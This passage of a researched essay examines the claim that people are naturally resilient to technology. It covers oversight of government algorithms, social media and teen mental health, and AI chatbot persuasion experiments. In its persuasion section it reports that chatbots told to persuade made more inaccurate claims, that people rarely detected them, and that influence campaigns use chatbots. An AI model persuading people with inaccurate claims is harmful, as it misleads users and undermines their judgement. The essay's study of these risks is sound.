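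The Act backs up natural alertness by calling for suitable design, and another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, Green thinks many such policies rest on an unchecked assumption that people can do the oversight asked of them, and the evidence suggests they can't. Second, the policies make algorithms look safe, which helps agencies justify using faulty ones, while the overseer may take the blame for mistakes that the agency or the vendor should have prevented.

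Working conditions make oversight harder. Reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, as Green says in *Green* (Hindi, 2025), a university news item. Even a caseworker with excellent judgement may not have time to use it with only four minutes per file.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then get a chance to review and approve the agency's case. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, just as the NTSB wanted to put it on aircraft manufacturers.

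His proposal has drawbacks. Wildavsky would have pointed out that delaying a useful algorithm also harms people, and the officials it would replace may never have had to prove that they decide well. An agency could answer the second objection by testing those officials' decisions the same way. The objection about delay is stronger for an algorithm that only sorts post than for one that can stop somebody's benefits.

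The test can be short. An agency that wants software to flag benefit fraud could have its caseworkers review 200 old files under their normal deadlines, each with a recommendation, 20 of them deliberately wrong. The agency would count how many of the 20 errors the caseworkers caught and how many correct recommendations they overturned. It would repeat the test a year later, when the caseworkers had grown used to the software.

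## Social media: young people are resilient

Pilots and caseworkers are adults whom an employer can train and test, but the people who must cope with social media in this debate are mostly children, who sign up at home without any training. They face several harms, including lost sleep, bullying, approaches from strangers and constant comparison with more popular classmates. A child who is little affected by one may be badly hurt by another.

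### Who said that children would cope

Marc Prensky, an American designer of educational games, came up with the best-known version of the idea in 2001. In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, he called students "native speakers" of the language of computers and said their teachers would always have an accent. He was writing about how schools should teach, not about depression, and social media hardly existed. But the term "digital natives" spread, and it suggested that children would pick up whatever they needed online without lessons, like a first language.

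Most young people don't have advanced digital skills. The International Computer and Information Literacy Study tested eighth-year pupils in about a dozen countries in 2018, and only about 2 per cent reached its top level, which involves judging the information they find. Even skilled children may not be protected from the harms that worry parents most. For example, a girl who is expert at retouching photographs may still feel worse after looking at other people's for an hour.

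Tanya Byron, a psychologist who reviewed children's online safety for the British government in 2008, described resilience as something adults have to build in children. She compared the internet to a public swimming pool, which has gates, lifeguards and a shallow end, and where children also learn to swim.

Technology companies rarely claimed that children are naturally resilient. In March 2021, when Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13, Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental-health benefits". In January 2024, with senators considering several child-safety bills, he told them that existing research had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people. Both statements were about the product rather than children's resilience. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram,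 gave a more general reassurance in a 2021 podcast. He compared social media to cars, which he said kill people but create far more value than they destroy, though cars are heavily regulated.

Other people treated the worry as one more technology panic. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has called it a moral panic, and Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a 2024 article in *The Atlantic* called *The Panic Over Smartphones Doesn't Help Teens*. Orben treats social media as the latest round of her cycle and notes that researchers now compare it to drugs, as Preston did with radio crime dramas.

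Some researchers find that heavy users of social media are, on average, only slightly less happy than other teenagers. This small difference does not show that children are resilient, because social media may be mostly harmless, or may help some children while it hurts others.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, describes children as "antifragile", meaning that they grow stronger through falls, quarrels and manageable risks. He is alarmed about smartphones because he thinks they have displaced the outdoor play that makes children stronger. In his view, resilience develops only with the right kind of practice.

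### What a small association can hide

The most influential evidence on the average comes from a 2019 paper by Orben and Andrew Przybylski, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*. They used three surveys covering more than 350,000 American and British teenagers. The answer can depend on how researchers define "well-being" and "technology use", so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in every defensible way they could and looked at the whole range of results. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. The association with eating potatoes was about the same size, and in one of the surveys the association with bullying was more than four times as large.

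A figure of 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which is small but can still represent many cases of depression. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers divide equally into heavy and light users, and that 70 of the heavy users and 50 of the light users are depressed. Use then explains about 0.4 per cent of the variation in depression, yet heavy users are 40 per cent more likely to be depressed. In a country with 10 million teenagers, the same difference would amount to 200,000 extra cases if social media caused all of it.

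It may not have caused any of them. These surveys can't establish causation, any more than the Surgeon General's surveys could for television.

Jean Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. When they analysed only girls' social media use in the same surveys, they found associations of about 0.11 to 0.24. This is a fair criticism of using the 0.4 per cent figure in an argument about Instagram. But the associations don't show the direction of cause, because an unhappy girl may also prefer Instagram to television.

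### When people stop using it

Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran one of the best early trials, published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited 1,661 American adults who were willing to leave Facebook for four weeks for about $100, and randomly chose which of them would do so. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 of a standard deviation, but knew less about the news.

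In 2025 a larger team that again included Allcott and Gentzkow reported a much bigger trial, conducted in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. Leaving for six weeks rather than one improved mood slightly, by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The improvement from leaving Instagram was mainly among women under 25.

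Reviewers who pool the smaller trials disagree. Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero. In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and her colleagues combined ten studies of people who gave up social media completely and found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction. Kaitlyn Burnell and her colleagues combined about thirty trials that year and found a small improvement. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch argue that very short trials mostly measure withdrawal, and that longer ones tend to show a benefit. Their explanation is plausible, but the 2025 trial lasted six weeks and its effects were still small.

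Participants in all these trials knew whether they had quit, and some of them will have felt better because they expected to. Most were adults or university students. Governments now face decisions about 13-year-olds, and nobody has run a large trial of this kind on them.

Facebook's early spread provided a natural experiment that avoids the problem of expectations. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread from college to college over about two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' answers to a national health survey at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 of a standard deviation, which the researchers put at about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. The effect was largest among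 the students most at risk of mental illness, judging by characteristics that Facebook could not have changed. Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

This is the strongest evidence that social media has harmed young people's mental health, but it concerns a website that students mostly visited on a computer, with no algorithmic feed of videos. Today's apps could be more harmful, or teenagers who grew up with them could handle them better.

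### Which teenagers are affected

To look for the vulnerable minority directly, Ine Beyens and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week how they felt and whether they had been browsing social media. Of these teenagers, 46 per cent felt better when they had been browsing, 44 per cent felt no different, and 10 per cent felt worse. The sample is too small to tell whether the true share who feel worse is 3 per cent or 20, and a bad mood after browsing isn't a mental illness.

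Age seems to matter too. In a 2022 study of British survey data, Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged about 11 to 13, boys aged about 14 to 15, and both at about 19. If the result holds up, a child who is resilient at one age may be vulnerable two years later.

In a 2018 *Nature* article, *Smartphones are bad for some teens, not all*, Odgers argued that teenagers who are already struggling offline have the worst experiences online. This is a more careful position than "children are resilient", and it implies that someone should find and help those who aren't resilient.

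### Why quitting alone is different

A trial that takes one person off an app leaves that person's friends on it. With teenagers, this could hide most of the app's effect. Suppose a class averages 70 on a well-being scale when no pupils use an app and 65 when they all do. A girl who quits alone gains 2 points from sleeping better and loses 2 because her friends make plans without her. A trial of pupils like her quitting alone would find no effect, although removing the app from the whole class would raise the class average by 5 points.

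Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found signs that American college students stay on TikTok partly because their peers do. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. A student may keep using an app to avoid isolation rather than because they enjoy it, so the number of users who seem content is weak evidence of how well people are coping. However, these amounts don't show whether giving up TikTok together would have improved the students' mental health.

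The Facebook natural experiment includes effects on a whole peer group, since everyone at a college got access at about the same time. Its estimate, 0.085, is close to the 0.09 that Allcott and colleagues found when individual adults quit. The groups and years are too different for a proper comparison, but the two estimates give no sign that group effects are many times larger than individual ones.

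Studies of school phone bans ought to provide better evidence. Victoria Goodyear and her colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and reported in 2025 that those at schools with strict phone rules had no better mental well-being than the others. But pupils at the stricter schools also spent about as long on their phones over the whole day, so the rules had barely changed the phone use that the researchers wanted to study. Sara Abrahamsson studied Norwegian schools that introduced bans at different times, and found less bullying and fewer girls seeking help for psychological symptoms after the bans. In January 2026, some twenty years after Facebook began, Orben and Dan Lewer announced a trial in Bradford, in northern England, with the right design. It will limit social media for whole year groups chosen at random.

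### Haidt and Odgers

Haidt starts his case by noting that the share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported major depression in the past year more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, when teenagers got smartphones and Instagram. He wants no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and much more unsupervised play.

In a March 2024 review of Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, Candice Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She said that depressed teenagers may simply use social media more. She suggested other reasons for the decline in young people's mental health in the United States, including economic hardship, violence, discrimination and the opioid epidemic.

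Haidt replied that he had cited experiments as well as correlations, and that her alternative explanations fit the timing poorly. The American economy was recovering for most of the 2010s, and girls' mental health also worsened in Britain, Canada and Australia, which have far less gun violence. Critics answer that the international pattern is uneven and that part of the rise comes from better detection. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie found that changes in screening and record-keeping explained much of the increase in hospital visits for suicidal behaviour among young people in New Jersey. Haidt points to suicides, which have also risen among American girls and which new screening rules can't explain.

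The effects measured in experiments are large enough to matter but much too small to account for the whole trend. Suppose that girls' depressive symptoms follow a bell curve and that 10 per cent of girls are above the threshold for depression. If social media makes every girl worse by 0.1 of a standard deviation, about what the better studies find, the share rises to roughly 12 per cent. Doubling it to 20 per cent would take a shift of about 0.44 of a standard deviation. For Haidt to explain the rest of the trend, the harm would have to build up over years, spread through peer groups or fall mainly on girls near the threshold. All three are reasonable guesses, but nobody has yet shown that their combined effect is large enough.

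Haidt and Odgers also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Haidt says that his proposals cost little and that parents can reverse them. Odgers worries that they draw attention away from mental health care and from adults' own problems, and that they cut some teenagers off from support. Her objection is stronger against an age limit than against a school phone rule. A gay teenager in a small town who loses his account may lose most of the people he can talk to, while a school rule takes away his phone only until the end of the school day.

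Official reviewers are similarly divided. The US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, a finding that Zuckerberg quoted to the senators. Seven months earlier, the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had said that nobody could yet conclude it was safe enough for children. Both statements can be true, because the National Academies were looking for proof of harm while Murthy wanted proof of safety.

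### What the companies had measured

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It said that on 11 of the survey's 12 issues, including loneliness and sadness but not body image, more of the struggling girls thought Instagram made things better than thought it made them worse.

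This was survey evidence, and a girl's opinion of what Instagram does to her is no better as proof than a gamer's opinion that shooting games calm him down. The 11 favourable answers are equally weak as proof. But the slide should have prompted an experiment.

According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, a 2020 Facebook study called Project Mercury found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The company ended the project and did not publish the results. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says the method was flawed because participants' expectations had influenced their answers. Academic trials have the same weakness, and researchers usually publish the result and explain the problem. If Meta had done so, Zuckerberg would have found it harder to make his 2024 statement to the senators.

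In an internal test called Project Daisy, Instagram hid the number of likes on posts and saw no change in teenagers' overall well-being, even though many had said that likes made them anxious. A survey by Meta and the University of Chicago, disclosed in a 2026 trial, found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers kept track of their own use. Teenagers who had been through more adverse events kept track of it less well. If these findings hold, parents protect teenagers less than the companies assume when they offer parental controls, and the children with the hardest lives are again the least protected.

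Some harms hardly show up in well-being scores. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the Senate in 2023 about an internal survey in which roughly 13 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Many of those children may have coped well, but few parents would accept that as a reason to let the advances continue.

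Facebook could have tested the effects of its products far earlier. In 2012 it altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users for a week to see whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would change what they wrote, so it had the tools to detect very small effects. The college health survey had been running since 2000, and Facebook finished spreading through the colleges in 2006. By combining the two, an outside economist could also have found Braghieri and colleagues' result before most teenagers owned a smartphone.

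### The American trials

People now argue over this evidence mainly in American courts. Thousands of individuals, school districts and states have sued, alleging that the companies designed their platforms to be addictive. In the first individual case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent on 25 March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026) reported the following month that Meta had appealed.

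Meta had argued that the woman's difficulties came from her life at home. That kind of argument is weaker in a negligence case than in public debate, where it is often persuasive because it implies that an ordinary child would have been fine. American law generally holds a defendant responsible for the full injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile, so long as the defendant's conduct helped cause it. The jury was deciding one person's case, so its verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager.

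In August, Meta settled with the states one week into a federal trial in Oakland, California, over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*, report that Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion. It also agreed to a hard cap on teenagers' daily time, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on features such as like counts. The payment is about a twelfth of Meta's 2025 revenue. Given Project Daisy, the change to like counts may achieve the least.

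Two more teenagers, a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, were due to have their claims tried in Los Angeles that autumn. They say they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at about 9. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that both had settled with TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta settled with the second on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with both by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). A settlement doesn't establish that a product did harm, since a jury never weighs the evidence and a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger award.

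### Australia's age limit

Australia adopted a general safeguard in November 2024, when its parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. More than 140 academics and other experts had signed an open letter opposing the idea as too blunt an instrument. The law took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and at least six other services. Its penalties apply to companies, not to children or parents.

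eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that companies had shut off 4.7 million accounts within days. This figure doesn't show how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares survey answers from children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law and three months after it. The comparison uses answers from 803 children, according to Internet Retailing.

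| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who did not know that their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

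The figures for use come from Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

Children rarely needed to be clever to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had one told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had listed their age as 16 or over. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers who had helped design Australia's age-check system opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

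Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65 per cent thought the law had not affected them. These results provide almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful. If leaving it improved a child's well-being by 0.1 of a standard deviation, and a tenth of children left, the average would rise by only 0.01. Chance could easily move the average of 803 children by several times as much. The survey also had no comparison group, and it ran from the end of one school year to the early months of the next.

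University of Newcastle researchers did include teenagers whom the law doesn't cover, following 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Daily use stayed level at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen at every age, the law had a slightly larger effect on younger teenagers than these figures suggest, though the sample is small once divided by age.

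The change in what children believe about each other may eventually matter more than the number of accounts. A law can make it normal for a 13-year-old not to be on Instagram, which no individual parent can do, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with other families fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent. But girls, about whom Haidt is most worried, were using social media as often as before and messaging apps more. Parents also knew less about what their children were doing, and a child who hides an account may be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong on it.

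The government is now trying to make the companies comply, and it plans to double the maximum fine of A$49.5 million. By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meanwhile Reddit and a libertarian group have challenged the law in the High Court. Reddit's lawyer called it "ill thought out" and a severe restriction on political debate (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The government's lawyers argue that the law is necessary to protect developing brains (Associated Press, *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed to protect*, 2026).

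That is the natural-resilience argument with an inborn weakness in place of an inborn strength, and it needs the same kind of evidence. The evidence has to show that the weakness applies to these platforms, at these ages, and to enough children to justify a rule that covers all of them. eSafety scheduled its twelve-month survey for November and December 2026 and another for a year later, both with larger samples than the first survey. The results will be much more useful if the platforms have started checking ages by then.

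## False information and AI persuasion: people are hard to fool

Klapper thought television audiences protected their opinions by choosing what to watch and forgetting what didn't suit them. Cognitive scientists have since proposed that people evolved a more general defence, which is to check what others tell them. This is probably the best scientific case for any version of the natural-resilience argument, and some researchers have used it to argue that fears about AI-generated falsehoods are exaggerated. But most of the evidence for it comes from speeches, advertisements and broadcasts, which, unlike chatbots, can't answer a listener's objections.

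### How people check what others tell them

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) note in *Epistemic Vigilance* that speakers often gain by misleading listeners. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good. Yet people depend on each other for most of what they know, so Sperber and colleagues infer that they can sort good information from bad well enough to benefit on average. They call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance and compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing it.

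Some of this checking concerns the source. A good informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it, so a friend who is an expert on Japanese prints is a reliable guide to them unless she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information.

People also check whether a claim fits with what they already believe. Suppose Andy thinks Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. Hardly anyone qualifies that young, so Andy must doubt either Lucy or his own belief about Gil's job. If he has no reason to trust Lucy, he will probably keep his belief. This check makes people slow to change their minds, and they usually don't believe a stranger who makes a surprising claim.

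A speaker can get past this check by giving reasons. If Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, she can point out that Steve keeps going to New York. Andy can then judge the argument himself instead of taking her word for the conclusion. Arguments therefore let people learn from someone they don't fully trust, but they also give a persuader a way to influence them.

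These checks are quick and imperfect. People are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the liar is a three-year-old child. They judge how trustworthy a face looks after seeing it for a tenth of a second, and looking for longer changes their judgment little. They compare a claim only with the few beliefs that came to mind while they were working out what it meant.

People also seem to check a claim less carefully when it doesn't matter to them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert taught people the supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and distracted some of them while telling them that a statement was false. The distracted people tended to remember the statement as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people believe first and check later. But Uri Hasson and his colleagues found no such effect with statements whose falsity would matter, such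 as "Patrick is a good father". Their finding is a good answer to the charge that people are simply gullible.

At most, the evolutionary argument shows that vigilance was good enough on average when people mostly dealt with speakers they knew and would meet again. Researchers have to measure whether it is good enough for a machine that can argue any position.

### Why mass persuasion usually fails

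Hugo Mercier, who worked on that paper with Sperber, takes the idea much further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are more often stubborn than gullible, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. He calls the underlying ability "open vigilance" because it also lets people change their minds when they see good evidence.

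The theory plausibly explains these failures. A politician on television is a stranger to most viewers, and they know that he wants their votes. He can't hear their objections, so he can't answer them. His message will therefore mostly please people who already agree with him.

Some of the best evidence comes from American elections. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign visits, calls, letters and advertisements in general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Mercier's other examples include Nazi propaganda, and historical research partly supports him. Maja Adena and her colleagues found that antisemitic radio broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but backfired where there was little such history. They also found that radio won the Nazis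 votes and party members once Hitler controlled it.

UNE's *Not Born Yesterday*, the abstract of a lecture by Mercier, says he can explain beliefs such as Pizzagate without assuming that people are credulous. Pizzagate was a 2016 rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. Almost nobody who professed to believe it tried to rescue the children, which suggests that most of them did not believe it in the way they believed in everyday dangers such as traffic. However, one man drove to the restaurant and fired a rifle inside, so the rumour put the staff in danger even though most believers did almost nothing.

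Traditions of Conflict's critical *Book Review* accepts that people are selective about what they believe but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The objection is sound because liars adapt to people's caution. For example, a careful buyer can reject most bad cars and still lose his savings to a dealer who knows what careful buyers look for.

### The forecast about generative AI

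By 2023 commentators were predicting that AI would flood the internet with convincing falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that these fears were overblown because misinformation is already plentiful and easy to produce, and most of it goes unread. A small group of very active users consumes most of the rest, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, producing more of it will make little difference.

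They were also sceptical that better fakes would help much. Photoshop had existed for decades, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, where they would never see the improved fakes. AI can also make reliable news more appealing. They cited a calculation that, because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. They thought the main obstacle to tailoring messages to each reader was the cost of reaching people, and that political advertising has small effects whether or not it is tailored.

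Much of this argument doesn't depend on vigilance, since even completely gullible people would be safe from a lie they never saw. Simon and colleagues also say that misinformation is rare in rich democracies because journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals work hard to keep it rare. The researchers admit that they have less evidence about other countries. Their argument therefore relies on institutions as well as human nature, and they want to strengthen those institutions.

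Simon and Altay made the same case about the 2024 elections in *Generative AI and elections*, and they were largely right, as the predicted catastrophe did not happen. Meta reported that December that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, and its figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers missed. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar view after examining 78 political uses of AI that year. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

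Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of that year's presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The campaign apparently relied on paid influencers and networks of accounts, which supports the view that distribution matters more than AI. The case gives less reassurance that voters are hard to fool, although nobody knows how many votes the campaign won.

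In a footnote, Simon and colleagues set aside the possibility that chatbots posing as people might befriend users and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". That was reasonable in 2023. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Evidence about articles and advertisements can't establish how well people resist persuasion in these conversations.

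### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, studied people who would be expected to be among the hardest to persuade, believers in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot argued against that evidence point by point. Their belief weakened, and the change lasted at least two months. Mercier can fairly claim this as support, since people changed their minds when given good reasons. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment, again led by Costello, in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so being willing to follow an argument helps people only if the argument is honest.

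*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so being able to answer objections seems to help.

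Hackenburg and colleagues varied how they trained and instructed the models to find out what made them persuasive:

- Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, much as Simon and colleagues would have expected.
- Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values.
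- A second AI system that picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies added about 2.3 points for openly available models.

Combining the most persuasive conditions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their factual claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78 per cent of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing.

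The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled debaters. Participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points, compared with a non-political chat | AI's lead, in points |
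|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to about 50 words. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

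AI also persuaded people to donate money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after their conversation. Compared with a control group, professional fundraising canvassers raised an extra 7p per person and the AI an extra 21p.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. People evidently drift back towards their old opinions, which gives some support to Mercier's view that they are stubborn. However,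 a campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election only needs its effect to last until they vote.

The participants were also paid volunteers, who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing subjects such as housing or taxation. Few people would do that unprompted with a political campaign's chatbot. Many participants probably had no strong opinion on the issue, and choosing a different party is a bigger step than moving a few points on a scale.

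As with Fox News, a small effect can still matter in a close race. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 1 per cent of 6 million voters, and 2 in every 100 of them switch to its candidate from the opponent. Those 1,200 switched votes change the margin by 2,400, more than four times Bush's margin in Florida in 2000. These numbers are invented, and the opponent could use a chatbot too.

### What the usual cues are worth

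People judge an argument partly by signs of effort. They once had reason to take a case with 37 relevant facts seriously, because somebody had probably spent hours studying the subject. AI can now produce such a case with almost no effort. The facts are still useful because most are true, but a listener can't tell which ones. If checking each claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 takes about an hour and a quarter, much longer than the 14-minute conversation.

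Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly the participant felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The correlation was 0.05, close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and inaccurate ones were just as strongly linked to people feeling they had learned a lot. These results are the strongest evidence against the idea that people are hard to fool. People who are slow to change their minds can still be unable to tell when the arguments that persuade them are false.

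Reputation discourages lying because people who are caught lose others' trust. The operator of an anonymous account can avoid this by discarding the account and opening another. The maker of a well-known chatbot would lose customers if the chatbot became notorious for lying, but only if somebody noticed the lies, and the participants mostly didn't. Researchers and journalists would have to test the chatbot and publish what they found, and somebody would have to organise and pay for that work.

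Self-interest is also hard to detect in a chatbot's arguments. A buyer knows why a car dealer praises a car, but a chatbot has no obvious stake in housing policy. Whoever wrote its instructions may have one, and the user usually can't see what they wrote.

Telling people that they are dealing with AI doesn't seem to protect them much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that has not found AI-written messages to be less persuasive when they are labelled as such. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced participants' reasoning whether they thought a person or a machine had written it. Warning them beforehand about AI lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly weaken the article's influence.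 Correcting the article afterwards did weaken its influence, though someone had to write the correction and get it to them. Only the warning and correction together removed the influence entirely.

Some persuasion might have no motive for people to detect. In the October 2025 interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), Altman said he worried that a model the whole world talks to might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. The economist Tyler Cowen answered that, as a professor, "I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually." Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Cowen's experience is relevant, but a professor sees his students for a few hours a week, and they also hear from other professors. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same model every day, a slight push could change public opinion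 even though each of them is hard to persuade.

### Influence campaigns that used ChatGPT

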